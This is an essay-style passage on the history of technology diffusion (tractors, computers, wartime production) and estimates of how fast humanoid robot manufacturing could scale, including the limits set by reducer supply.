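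Farmers kept horses alongside tractors because early tractors couldn't do all of a horse's jobs. The first petrol tractors were enormous and useful mainly for ploughing. The Farmall of 1924 was the first that could weed between rows of growing crops, and it was among the first with a power take-off, which drives a towed machine directly from the engine. Rubber tyres made tractors good at hauling. One manufacturer introduced them on its new models in 1932, and within six years 95 per cent of new tractors had them. Most farms couldn't do without horses altogether until the early 1940s.

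Manuelli and Seshadri's *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* tested whether farmers should have switched sooner, using a model in which farmers always choose the most profitable mix of tractors, horses and labour. Farmers in the model have no trouble borrowing, need no time to learn and have no attachment to their horses. Given actual wages and prices, and an index of tractor quality that more than doubled between 1920 and 1955, the model predicted a number of tractors that closely followed the real one.

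The model predicted about 30 per cent too few tractors in the late 1950s when only wages were held at their 1910 level, and far too few, especially after 1940, when only tractor quality was. Wages mattered because horses needed more labour than tractors, so they became uneconomic once farm wages rose. Those wages doubled during the 1940s.

The model's fit in 1910 and 1960 is weaker evidence for it, because Manuelli and Seshadri chose some of its parameters to match the data for those years. They also adjusted general productivity so that farm output would match each year. The model also does well between those two dates, which is a better test. But it takes the improvement in tractors as given, so it can show that farmers responded sensibly to the tractors on sale, but not why engineers took more than thirty years to make one that could replace a horse. AI that sped up engineering could shorten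 that part of the delay.

Olmstead and Rhode emphasise another cause, which is that horses became cheaper to use as tractors replaced them. In real terms, a grown horse in 1925 cost less than half what it had in 1915. Feed became cheaper too, partly because tractors freed land that had fed working animals. Manuelli and Seshadri reply that holding horse prices at their 1910 level hardly changes their result, since the purchase price was a small part of the cost of using a horse. But their test doesn't cover the price of feed, which was a larger expense.

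This disagreement matters for robots because robots would compete with workers, and wages are most of what a worker costs an employer. If AI took over desk jobs and many of the people who lost them looked for manual work, manual wages could fall. Suppose a $100,000 robot replaces one full-time worker for 2,000 hours a year. At a wage of $20 an hour, the robot pays for itself in two and a half years, and at $10 it takes five. Farm wages fell by half between 1930 and 1934, which Manuelli and Seshadri think may help explain why farmers were reluctant to buy tractors then. The payback time would depend much less on wages if the robot worked around the clock.

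Olmstead and Rhode also argue that farmers switched from horses to tractors faster than the number of horses suggests. In the early 1920s, the price of a grown horse fell sharply relative to the cost of raising one, and breeding fell sharply too. Horses already on the farm kept working for years, but breeders had stopped replacing many of them. The equivalent early sign for robots would be firms designing new production lines for machines while people still worked on the old ones.

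Many farmers used a tractor without owning one. Surveys between 1915 and 1922 found that at least 40 per cent of tractors did some work for hire. Companies could likewise hire robots by the hour, which would help small firms that couldn't afford to buy a robot or didn't have enough work for one. Many farmers who bought a tractor reorganised their farms around it. In North and South Dakota, 44 per cent of buyers took on more land, an average of 139 acres each. By 1960, tractors were saving the work of at least 1.7 million people a year, about a quarter of farm employment at the time.

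### Computers and the J-curve

The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. US productivity growth had slowed in the 1970s, just as companies were buying more and more computers, and economists called this the productivity paradox. David offered an explanation by comparing computers to electric motors, a promising technology that factory owners had already had for years by 1900 but had gained little from.

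Some economists thought instead that the statistics missed the benefits of computers, and others thought that people had expected too much of them. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution*, a later paper defending David's comparison, argues that both explanations are compatible with his, because the slow move to a new way of organising production can itself lead to poor measurement and disappointed hopes.

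Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson describe one such measurement problem in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). To benefit from a new technology, firms have to redesign processes, write software and train people. Official statistics count much of this effort as a cost but leave out most of the value it creates. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms make these investments, and its growth is too high later, when the investments pay off. On a graph, the error is shaped like a J.

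Suppose 100 workers make 100 tables a week. The company moves ten workers to redesigning the workshop for a year, and output falls to 90 tables a week. The next year, all 100 workers return to making tables and produce 120 a week. Measured productivity falls by 10 per cent and then rises by a third. If statisticians had counted the redesign as worth ten tables a week, productivity would have stayed level in the first year and risen by 20 per cent in the second.

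Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimate that by the end of 2017 US total factor productivity was 15.9 per cent higher than the official figure, once the unmeasured investments that accompanied computer hardware and software are counted. Even in the official figures, US productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, more than four decades after the first commercial computers, then slowed again about ten years later.

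The J-curve suggests that weak early productivity figures are not enough reason to dismiss a technology. But people can use the same argument to defend a technology that will never raise productivity, because in the first years the statistics would look much the same in either case. Data on how much firms were spending on redesign and training would help, but the official figures mostly leave that spending out.

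AI that passed the cognitive threshold would change the J-curve, because much of the hidden investment is thinking, such as working out a new production process or teaching staff to use it. If AI did most of that work cheaply, the workshop would have to take far fewer people off the tables. Moving walls and installing machines would still take time.

### Faster arrival, uneven use

Economists may have picked the famous cases of factories, farms and computers because they were slow. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies sooner. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a World Intellectual Property Organization paper, adds newer digital and energy technologies and finds an average lag of 41 years for 31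 technologies in 139 countries.

These averages measure the time from a technology's invention until it reaches a country, and they include poor countries that it reached very late. They don't mean that an economy needs four decades to reorganise. Marginal Revolution's *If technology has arrived everywhere, why has income diverged?* (2018) gives an average lag of 130 years for a spinning technology dated to 1779. An invention that reached one country immediately and another after 90 years would also have an average lag of 45 years.

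*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) estimates when 25 technologies reached each of 139 countries and how much people used them afterward. Poor countries now get new technologies much sooner after rich ones than they used to, but the gap in how intensively they use them has widened. The World Intellectual Property Organization's paper finds that developing economies use technologies about half as intensively as advanced ones. A country could therefore import its first humanoid robots soon after China or the United States but wait much longer for them to affect its output.

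For the pace within a country or industry, economists often measure how long adoption takes to rise from 10 to 90 per cent. Manuelli and Seshadri collected these figures from earlier research:

| Technology | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|
| Hybrid maize | 4 to 12 |
| A group of 21 innovations | 15 |
| Most of a group of 265 innovations | 15 to 30 |
| Diesel locomotives | 25 |
| Steam locomotives | 54 |

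Hybrid maize was unusually easy to adopt because farmers buy seed every year and could plant the hybrid in the same fields with the same equipment. A humanoid robot that did a job as well as a person, at a lower cost, would have some of the same advantages. But diesel locomotives also ran on existing track, and they still took 25 years to spread. Manuelli and Seshadri think railways waited because early diesels were not good enough, and switched in the 1940s when better engines and higher wages made it worthwhile. A technology that works with existing infrastructure can still spread slowly if it is expensive or unreliable.

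Adoption seems to be getting faster. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, find that countries' levels of use have converged three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones. Extending such a trend very far is risky. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, recall that the historian Henry Adams derived a general law of acceleration from the growth of coal extraction and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

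### Trying AI and reorganising around it

Binder points out that people have taken up generative AI, which produces text, images or code, faster than they took up the personal computer or the internet. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the significance of this in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). In an August 2024 survey they cite, about 40 per cent of US adults had used generative AI, but most used it only occasionally, so it was involved in 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

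Those figures are two years old, and AI systems have become far more capable since. Programmers at the leading AI companies now have AI write most of their code. But they work for the firms that understand the technology best, and a computer can check much of their output. Their experience may show how other desk work will change, but not how soon.

A firm can try AI by giving everyone a chatbot, but it has reorganised only if it has changed who does what. For example, an insurer might let AI handle claims from start to finish and move the former claims staff to disputes. Surveys of whether firms use AI can't distinguish trying it from reorganising, and even figures for working hours spent using AI do so only roughly, because someone could spend those hours writing reports that nobody needs.

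How quickly people tried chatbots is also weak evidence of how quickly they will adopt robots, because they could use chatbots on phones and computers they already owned. Buyers of robots will have to pay for a new machine, as early buyers of personal computers did.

### A new machine or a new worker

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy gradually even if its abilities improve quickly. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into useful products and getting people to adopt those products. They say adoption can go only as fast as people, organisations and institutions change, and they give electrification as one example. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, because users there have good reason to wait for proof that a system is safe.

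Binder thinks AI that could do human work would enter the economy more as skilled labourers do than as cars or trains did, which makes cars and trains the wrong kind of example. Car owners needed roads, fuel stations and mechanics, whereas a new electrician needs an address and a description of the problem, and can ask questions if something is unclear. If AI could learn any job from an explanation and a few demonstrations, a firm would not have to understand the technology or invent a use for it.

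The years before 1914 are a partial test of this, because immigrants equal to about 1 per cent of the population were arriving in the United States each year. Employers could put them to work using existing methods, which supports Binder. But manufacturing productivity grew slowly in those years, and the big reorganisation of factories came after immigration had stopped and wages had risen. David and Wright treat this change in the labour market as one of several causes of the reorganisation, so the evidence is only suggestive. Still, cheap AI workers might raise output quickly while weakening firms' incentive to redesign production around them.

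The comparison with labour also becomes less useful at large scale. A company with 100 employees can absorb five good recruits in a month. If 1,000 arrived on the same day, however skilled, the company would need more customers, more equipment and a different way of making decisions. Robots would also need space, power and repairs. The company would then have the reorganisation problem that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

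AI might solve part of that problem itself, as Sarma and colleagues suggest. An AI engineer in 1900 could have designed a single-storey factory, worked out the best order for the machines and taught the staff to run it. But it could not have made an old but working mill worth scrapping, or persuaded state governments to take over regulating electric utilities from towns.

New companies can also bring change when existing ones are slow to adapt. A start-up with AI managers and robot workers has no old habits to change, and it can take customers from firms that do. New businesses can appear very quickly when a technology looks profitable. According to Olmstead and Rhode, the number of American tractor makers rose from six in 1905 to 186 in 1921. About two-thirds of them had left the business by 1924, and the eight established makers of farm equipment soon dominated the market. These firms already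 had dealers and knew what farmers needed, and they learned to make engines more easily than most car makers learned to serve farmers. Established firms may therefore have greater advantages than Binder's profit argument implies.

### Which delays a human-shaped robot would avoid

The advantage of the human form is greatest for the first robots in an existing workplace:

| Cause of delay | Would a humanoid robot avoid it? |
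|---|---|
| Redesigning the workplace | Yes for simple replacement of workers, no for the largest gains |
| Equipment that is too good to scrap | Mostly, because the robot can use it |
| Training | Partly, because people must still learn to manage the robots |
| Regulation | No |
| Lack of trust | No, although small trials are easier |

Once AI no longer needs large numbers of examples, training a humanoid robot should take little time, and developers could copy what one robot learned to others of the same type. The people working with them would still have to learn when to step in and what to do after a fault. Regulation could be stricter for humanoids than for machines behind a fence, because a heavy robot that walks among people can fall on them. A landlord or hospital might also refuse to allow one on the premises until an insurer agreed to cover any damage it caused.

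Trust depends on a record of safe work, which can take a long time to build. If a robot has a dangerous failure once in 10,000 hours on average, a trial with one robot would probably take more than a year to reveal it. A hundred robots could log the same number of hours in days. But firms would learn little from a hundred robots doing the same easy job, and some faults appear only after months of wear.

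Old factories would delay change less in an economy that was already growing fast. Suppose firms retire 4 per cent of their original plants each year. If total capacity stays the same, new plants make up about a third of it after ten years. If capacity grows by 3 per cent a year, they make up half. If it grows by 40 per cent a year, doubling about every two years, they make up 98 per cent, and firms can design nearly all their capacity for machines from the start. Humanoids would therefore be most useful in the early years, while most work still took place in buildings made for people. How long those years lasted would depend on how quickly firms could build new plants.

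## The history of rapid industrial build-ups: how fast output has grown under pressure

Wars are the main historical guide to how quickly firms can build factories when output is urgently needed. In May 1940, President Roosevelt called for 50,000 military aircraft, and the economists Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets estimated that the United States lacked the capacity to make them. American factories made about twice that number in 1944 alone, according to *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023), a study of wartime aircraft plants.

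A robot that could do most manual work would cause a similar sudden, large rise in demand, but it is unclear how far wartime growth rates would carry over.

### Six surges in output

Denain and Rivière collected cases in which demand for a complicated product suddenly jumped. For each case they give the yearly multiplier, which is one year's output divided by the previous year's, before and after the shock. The last two columns here follow from theirs by arithmetic:

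| Case | Multiplier before | Multiplier after | Acceleration | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 | 5 months |
| Small attack drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 30 months |
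| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 16 months |

After the shock, US fighter production grew by a factor of 2.8 a year. That is a continuous growth rate of ln(2.8) = 1.03 per year, so production doubled every 0.69/1.03 years, or eight months. Before the shock, it took about three years to double.

The acceleration is the second multiplier divided by the first. Denain and Rivière conclude that a shock speeds up production by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 "in the most comparable cases", a range that runs from Soviet tanks to American fighters. Two of the six cases fall outside this range, rubber far above it and drones below it, so the range makes the record look more consistent than it is. In an industry that had not been growing, output would double in nearly four years with an acceleration of 1.2 and in five months with one of 4.7.

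Rubber is an outlier partly because the country made almost none before the war, so any substantial output would have been a huge multiple of the starting level. The drone figure is harder to explain, because makers of small attack drones went from working in artisan workshops to producing more than two million a year. Worldwide growth of 32 per cent a year is too slow to fit that, unless the worldwide count includes a large older industry.

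A shock that multiplies the yearly growth multiplier by 1.4 to 2.2 adds 0.34 to 0.79 to the continuous growth rate, so it shortens doubling times most for products that were growing slowly. Production of robotic arms now doubles about every eight years, and a shock of this size would cut that to between 10 and 20 months. For four-legged robots, the doubling time would fall from ten months to between five and seven. Six cases are too few to show whether old and young industries respond in the same way.

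American tank production grew at a continuous rate of 1.5 a year, about twice the maximum that Binder calculates for a whole economy running its equipment almost around the clock. A single industry can exceed that maximum because it can take steel, machine tools and workers from other industries.

### How car makers built bombers

American car makers converted factories to make military vehicles. But Ford built a new plant at Willow Run in Michigan to make bombers, reusing mainly its managers and methods.

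Before the war, aircraft makers built to order, largely by hand. Charles Sorensen, Ford's head of production, visited the Consolidated factory in San Diego and compared its work to a tailor fitting a suit. Mass production meant dividing the aircraft into interchangeable parts, making each part in quantity and arranging the machines in the order of assembly. Sorensen claimed Ford could make a bomber every hour this way.

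Ford's Willow Run plant took about three years to reach a rate of nearly one bomber an hour. Construction began in March 1941 and parts production that September, according to *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, a history of the site by The Henry Ford museum. The plant completed only 56 bombers in 1942 and 37 in January 1943, according to SlashGear's *Which Planes Did Ford Make During WW2*, which attributes the slow start to constant design changes by the government as well as the car makers' methods. It finished its thousandth bomber in November 1943. In April 1944, workers made 453 bombers in 468 hours, The Henry Ford reports, a pace that would have matched 1942's entire output in 58 hours. The cost of each bomber fell from $379,000 to $216,000, according to Assembly Magazine.

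The military helped by accepting standard aircraft models and customising them afterwards at separate modification centres, so that production lines could keep running. Robot makers would face a similar choice between freezing a design to build it in quantity and improving it while the technology is still new.

Ilzetzki's monthly records cover the whole aircraft industry. From the start of 1942, hours worked and factory floor space both grew about 2.5-fold, while the number of aircraft produced grew 3.5-fold. Labour hours per aircraft therefore fell by about 30 per cent, even though the average aircraft became much heavier. But nearly three-quarters of the growth in aircraft numbers (on a logarithmic scale) came from adding people and space, and the rest from using them better.

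Economists have long attributed such gains to experience. But the government also gave more orders to the plants it expected to do well, so a productive plant would have gained experience in any case. To get around this, Ilzetzki used orders for the same broad type of aircraft at other plants. Those orders depended on whether the generals wanted bombers or fighters that month, not on how efficient any one plant was. An extra 1 per cent of demand raised a plant's output per hour by about a third of a per cent within a year.

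The gains were 60 to 100 per cent larger in plants that had been using their equipment most intensively at the start. These plants also subcontracted more work and seem to have adopted assembly-line methods sooner. Managers apparently made difficult changes once they had run out of easier ways to raise output. New floor space came into use about nine months after the plants had paid for it, so it could not raise output quickly.

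Manufacturing as a whole did much worse than the aircraft plants. In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (2023), the economic historian Alexander Field calculates that total factor productivity in US manufacturing fell by 5.1 per cent a year from 1941 to 1945, or nearly a fifth in all. He mainly blames the sudden switch to products that factories had little experience of making. Both findings can be true, because a plant can improve quickly at making a new product and still be less productive than it was at making the old one. If car makers switched to robots in a hurry, they would probably lose car production at once and take months or years to become good at making robots.

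### Synthetic rubber from almost nothing

Early in 1942, Japan captured the plantations that supplied 97 per cent of America's natural rubber. The United States then built a synthetic rubber industry of 51 plants for about $700 million. *The World War II US Rubber Famine* (Field, 2026) disputes the many histories that call the result a miracle.

Output of the main type of synthetic rubber, in figures from the Polymer Science Learning Center, grew very unevenly:

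| Year | Output (tons) | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 3,721 | – |
| 1943 | 182,259 | 49 |
| 1944 | 670,268 | 3.7 |
| 1945 | 756,042 | 1.1 |

An industry that starts from almost nothing can multiply its output enormously in its first full year of production and hardly grow two years later. A single average of 4.65 does not show this pattern. The pattern supports Denain and Rivière's doubts about the present growth rate of humanoid robots.

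Denain and Rivière say that the synthetic rubber industry took four years to build, even with wartime urgency and heavy government spending. Part of that time went on deciding whether to build the plants. Chemists already knew how to make the rubber from styrene and butadiene. Companies sold styrene, but nobody made butadiene in quantity. Standard Oil of New Jersey had a plan ready by November 1940. Jesse Jones, who controlled the government's lending agencies, cancelled it in February 1941 because he didn't want to spend public money on expensive plants without an extraordinary emergency. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December, nobody had started building a butadiene plant. Builders finished the first in April 1943.

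The choice of process caused further delay. Standard wanted to make butadiene from petroleum, which was expected to be cheaper in the long run but needed complicated plants and an untested process. Making it from alcohol was simpler, and the country had large grain surpluses left from the Depression. All three big alcohol plants opened in 1943 and produced far more than their rated capacity. The three largest petroleum plants started only in 1944 and produced less than their rated capacity. By the end of June 1944, alcohol had supplied three-quarters of the butadiene.

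A capable AI engineer might have recommended alcohol from the start, but it might not have saved the year that Jones lost. Well-informed people had already warned him that Japan could cut off the supply, and he thought the risk was small.

Once butadiene was plentiful, other shortages held production back. Synthetic rubber was harder to work with than natural rubber, and products containing it took up to a third more labour to make. From January to August 1944, a lack of milling machinery limited how much rubber of any kind factories could process. Then they ran short of workers and, in early 1945, of carbon black, an additive. Manufacturers also had to blend some natural rubber into almost every product. By the end of 1944 the country had only 93,650 long tons of natural rubber left, while synthetic rubber that nobody could use piled up. A robot maker that solved its most obvious parts shortage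 could likewise find that another part was scarce.

The programme succeeded partly because the government limited other uses of rubber. To save tyres, it rationed petrol nationwide and set a speed limit of 35 miles an hour, as recommended by the Rubber Survey Committee, which Roosevelt had appointed in 1942.

Other attempts to replace the lost rubber failed under the same pressure. Congress paid for plantations of guayule, a desert shrub that contains rubber, but the plants take four years to mature, and farmers ploughed most of them under before they could yield much. Officials expected 120,000 long tons of wild rubber from Latin America in 1944 and got 32,800. Neither effort appears in Denain and Rivière's comparison, which covers only products whose output rose. If analysts mostly remember the build-ups that worked, historical growth rates will overstate how fast a new industry is likely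 to grow.

### Four-legged robots in China

Output can grow at wartime rates without a war. World production of four-legged robots rose from a few thousand a year to about 81,000 in 2025, doubling every ten months, or growing 2.3-fold a year. That is faster than Soviet tank production grew in wartime and somewhat slower than American fighter production did. Output of robotic lawn mowers has been growing faster still, by more than 300 per cent a year.

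Chinese manufacturers led the growth in four-legged robots by making them cheap. Unitree has about 40 per cent of the world market. Denain and Rivière report that Chinese makers charge over 90 per cent less than Boston Dynamics, the American company known for its robot dog, and that the simplest models cost about $1,600. At these prices, buyers found the robots worth using for inspection and security.

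Chinese firms succeeded in solar panels and electric-car batteries by accepting low profit margins and investing heavily. Denain and Rivière see the same approach among makers of robot parts, whose suppliers and customers often work in the same district and can test a new design quickly. Construction is also fast. Tesla's Shanghai plant was making trial cars eight months after work began on the site.

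This growth happened without an emergency or a government buying the whole output. But it started from a tiny base, and many parts came from suppliers that already served other industries. Growth can also stall later, as it did for robotic arms, a much older product. Manufacturers were already making close to hundreds of thousands a year in the 1990s, but production then stayed flat until China's factories began buying them in the 2010s.

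### Who pays, and who does the work

Wartime manufacturers took little commercial risk. Most aircraft contracts repaid a firm's audited costs and added a fixed fee for each aircraft, so the government bore the loss if a plant performed poorly. The government could also decide which industries got scarce materials. ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008) describes how rubber companies and universities shared their patents. Competing robot makers would be unlikely to do the same.

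A robot boom would depend much more on private investors than wartime production did, and they have to consider what happens when demand falls. Wartime production dropped sharply as soon as the orders stopped. The largest of the government's synthetic rubber plants, at Institute, West Virginia, closed in 1946, according to the West Virginia Encyclopedia. Demand for a robot that could replace a worker should last longer than demand for bombers, but each company would still risk building too much or backing a design that a rival soon improved on.

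However, investment in humanoid robots could grow much larger. Military aircraft purchases peaked at about a tenth of pre-war US GDP. A tenth of US GDP in 2022 was about $2.6 trillion, more than 200 times the nearly $12 billion invested in humanoid robots this year. Because billions of people do physical work, Denain and Rivière think the economic incentive to build a capable robot could far exceed the incentive in any case they compared. They leave open whether the wartime rates are too optimistic or too pessimistic for robots. In the rubber programme, more money could not make a shrub grow faster or an untested process work, which suggests that extra money helps most when firms can spend it on several routes at once.

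The biggest difference between these build-ups and a robot build-up is labour. People did the work in all the earlier ones, and Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary engineers and factory workers would also run the robot build-up, at least at first. Wartime aircraft plants struggled to find and keep staff. In the median plant, production workers averaged nearly 50 hours a week in 1942. The median plant lost 5 per cent of working hours to absences at the start of 1943 and about 7 per cent by the end of the year.

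Even so, the median plant never used more than 52 per cent of its capacity, which Ilzetzki defined as the hours that would have been worked if its busiest shift had run all day and night. With robots for every shift, the same buildings could in principle have produced nearly twice as many aircraft, provided that the supply of engines and other parts kept up. After that one-time jump, faster growth would have needed more plants, which robots could also have helped to build.

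Robots would have helped less with synthetic rubber. Nearly 7,000 men built the Institute plant around the clock in 12-hour shifts, seven days a week, so robots could not have added working hours to the site. They would have had to work faster than the men or build more plants at the same time. Much of the delay elsewhere came from indecision, shortages of equipment such as valves and pumps, and a process that didn't work well at first. In a robot build-up, people would have to build most of the first factories, because there would be few robots at that stage.

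## Production estimates: how many humanoid robots could be built, and how soon

Two published estimates of how many robots the world could build quickly differ by a factor of about 100. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd thinks converted car factories might be producing a billion robots a year in under five years. In a study published by the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière instead counted factories and parts, and they consider 5 to 10 million humanoids a year plausible three years after demand jumps.

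Both estimates assume that robots can already do most manual work, so makers can sell as many as they produce. Neither includes help from advanced AI or the robots themselves in building the factories.

### Converting car factories by weight

Todd starts from production of about 10,000 humanoids a year, at about $100,000 each. He thinks a robot that could replace a worker might give car makers enough incentive to convert their factories, as American car makers did in the Second World War.

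The world makes about 90 million cars a year. At 1,500 kilograms each, they weigh 135 billion kilograms in total. A humanoid weighs about 80 kilograms, so that equals the weight of 1.7 billion robots. Todd assumes that only half of the car industry's capacity would switch to making robots, which gives about 840 million a year, or roughly a billion.

Todd presents this as an order-of-magnitude estimate and asks readers who know manufacturing whether it is feasible. If makers couldn't use car factories, he expects the build-up to take much longer. Tesla has had many years in which its car production more than doubled, but even at one doubling a year, going from 10,000 robots to a billion would take 17 years. Todd's lower bound is growth of 30 per cent a year, which many large companies have sustained. At that rate, the same increase would take 44 years.

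### What a robot would cost

Solar panels became about 20 per cent cheaper with each doubling of production, and Todd applies the same experience curve to robots. Raising output from 10,000 to 10 million a year takes about ten doublings. Since 0.8 to the power of 10 is 0.107, the cost per robot would fall from $100,000 to about $10,700. This calculation uses yearly rather than cumulative output, but both rise by about the same factor when growth is steady.

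Todd notes that estimates for other industries range from 5 to 40 per cent per doubling. The choice makes an enormous difference over this many doublings:

| Fall in cost per doubling | Cost at 10 million robots a year | Cost at a billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $60,000 | $43,000 |
| 20% | $10,700 | $2,500 |
| 40% | $600 | $21 |

Costs could not follow the steepest curve down to $21 a robot, because the metal alone would cost more than that. For a mature industry, Todd instead estimates the cost from the amount of material. A humanoid uses about a tenth as much material as a car, and a car costs around $10,000 to make, so a robot might eventually cost $1,000. He doubles that to $2,000 in case the parts for fine movement stay hard to manufacture.

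The starting price is also uncertain, because today's humanoids differ so much. humanoid.guide's *Machina 2026* (2026), a set of notes on a conference talk, mentions that Walmart lists Unitree's small G1 for $40,000. The G1 can't yet replace a worker, so its price is a poor starting point for estimating the price of a robot that could. Forecasters are fairly confident that prices will fall. In July 2026, the 112 people who had answered Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot* gave a 74 per cent chance to a robot that can learn new tasks from video and costs less than $20,000. However, learning from video is a lower standard than replacing a worker.

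A $10,000 robot costs about 40 cents an hour if its price is spread over three years of continuous work. Todd allows a third of the purchase price each year for maintenance, which roughly doubles the hourly cost. Electricity adds 3 cents an hour, at 0.3 kilowatts and 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. Running the AI might cost $10 an hour at first, but he expects better algorithms to cut that about threefold each year, to little more than a cent after six years. The total is then about 80 cents an hour, or 20 cents for a $2,000 robot.

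Repairs could easily cost more than Todd allows. One reader pointed out that a car driven 20 hours a day would cover about a million miles in three years and would probably need new engines and gearboxes in that time.

Early robots would be much more expensive to use. By the same method, hardware and maintenance for a $100,000 robot cost $7.60 an hour. If it worked at half human speed for half the hours, the equivalent of one hour of human work would cost about $30, more than the $20 an hour that a US manual worker earns. Buyers would have less reason to order millions of robots, so prices might fall slowly.

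### Twenty very large factories

Denain and Rivière's estimate of six to nine months for a new factory in China assumes that cost is not a constraint, and 10 to 12 months is more usual. Most of the difficulty is in the production line. Engineers have to install precision equipment, check that it works accurately and develop the process, while managers train the staff.

In the West, where a new plant takes two years or more, companies could save time by converting car plants. Ford converted its 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville, Kentucky, from petrol to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months. Until new or converted plants open, robot output can't rise much above its existing trend.

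Denain and Rivière base their estimate of the factory space robots need on RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot plant owned by the American company Agility Robotics. Agility aims to make 10,000 humanoids a year there, but Denain and Rivière assume it can reach only 6,000. That is 0.09 robots per square foot a year, close to the 0.1 cars of a car factory. At that rate, making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, or some 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the plants would take about 40,000 workers, and running them would take between 40,000 and 120,000.

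But RoboFab makes only 150 to 500 robots a year. If makers did no better, they would need 12 to 40 times as much space. Agility plans to employ 500 people at RoboFab, and the same staffing across all 20 plants would take nearly 800,000 people. The estimate therefore depends on robot makers becoming about as efficient as car makers, which seems achievable but would take practice.

### Reducers

Once the factories exist, they will need parts, of which reducers are the scarcest. Suppliers already make so many cameras, bearings and batteries that even a hundred times as many robots would not strain supply. A million humanoids a year would use less than 0.1 per cent of the world's cameras.

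A reducer sits between a motor and a joint. Electric motors spin fast but turn with little force, while a joint needs to turn slowly with more force. If a robot holds a 5-kilogram box 60 centimetres from its shoulder, the shoulder needs 5 × 9.8 × 0.6, or about 29 newton-metres, of torque (turning force), ignoring the weight of the arm. A small motor might turn 3,000 times a minute and produce only 0.4 newton-metres. A 100-to-1 reducer slows it to 30 turns a minute and raises the torque to 40 newton-metres, less what friction takes away. Without the reducer, the shoulder would need a far larger and heavier motor.

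Humanoids use three main types of reducer. Planetary reducers, in which small gears circle a central one, suit joints that carry a lot of weight, such as the hips. Cycloidal reducers are common in elbows. Strain wave reducers, also called harmonic reducers, fit into tight spaces such as wrists and fingers. The motor in a strain wave reducer turns an oval plug inside a thin, flexible gear, pressing the gear's teeth against a rigid ring. The ring commonly has two more teeth than the gear, so each turn of the motor moves the gear by only two teeth, and a gear with 200 teeth goes round once for every 100 turns of the motor.

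Denain and Rivière divided the world's yearly output of each part by the number in a simple humanoid. For example, suppliers make about 3 million planetary reducers a year and a robot needs six, so there are enough for 500,000 robots. The last column follows from theirs:

| Part | Humanoids a year at present supply | Increase needed for 10 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 20-fold |
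| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 20-fold |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 | 10-fold |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 | 8-fold |
| High-resolution joint position sensors | 1,250,000 | 8-fold |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 | 7-fold |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 | 2-fold |

The ceiling of 500,000 is about 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025. Humanoid makers could reach it only if they got every suitable reducer in the world. Makers of robotic arms and other machines would keep buying reducers too, so the practical limit is lower.

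More complex hands could lower the estimate further. Each independently moving finger joint needs its own actuator, usually a motor with some form of gearing. The robot in this calculation has fairly simple hands and 22 reducers in all. Denain and Rivière report that Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and they estimate that hands this complex could triple the number of reducers per robot or more. If all 100 hand actuators had strain wave reducers, the present supply of 12 million would be enough for only about 107,000 robots. The hand reducers would also have to be much smaller than those for other joints, and existing suppliers may not be able to make enough of them.

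Many early jobs wouldn't need such hands. Moving boxes in a warehouse takes little finger control, and Physical Intelligence's robots have done delicate work with simple grippers. A maker could therefore build more robots by giving them simpler hands, but this would leave jobs such as wiring and sewing to people.

The count of strain wave reducers may also be too high. According to Global Times' *China updates standards for key robot component amid rising demand* (2026), a consultancy put Chinese shipments for robots at only 1.4 million in 2025. That figure excludes other countries and other uses, but it is far below 12 million. If humanoid makers could buy only 3 million worldwide, strain wave reducers would limit them to 250,000 robots a year, half the limit the other two types set.

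### Making reducers faster

Suppliers should be able to expand reducer production much faster than chip production. Reducers must be made to micrometre precision, about a thousand times coarser than the nanometre precision of chipmaking, and they don't require a clean room. The consultancy quoted by Global Times expects Chinese shipments of reducers for robots to grow by about 72 per cent a year, reaching 20.7 million in 2030. At 12 per robot, that would be enough for 1.7 million humanoids.

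Changing how parts are made could help more than building more plants like today's. The head of Schaeffler's Chinese business told the World Robot Conference in August that the industry generally cuts reducer parts with machine tools, which is too slow for mass production (张, 2026, *世界机器人大会上，专家热议*). Schaeffler, a German supplier of car parts, wants to press them into shape instead, which takes seconds per part. Factor Automotor's *Schaeffler desarrolla componentes para robots humanoides a bajo costo* reports that, according to the company, the process cuts production costs by 25 per cent and material use by up to 75 per cent. Production in Germany is due to start in 2027.

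These are a supplier's claims about a product that isn't yet in production. Factor Automotor says reducers make up as much as half the cost of a humanoid, so even if the claims hold, a 25 per cent saving on reducers would cut the total by at most an eighth. Higher production volume would be a greater benefit than the saving.

The Schaeffler manager also said that assembling a single robot joint still requires workers to fit dozens of bolts. A speaker from a robotics company at the same event said that firms preparing for mass production often have to develop parts themselves because no supplier makes them well enough.

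### Output by the end of 2030

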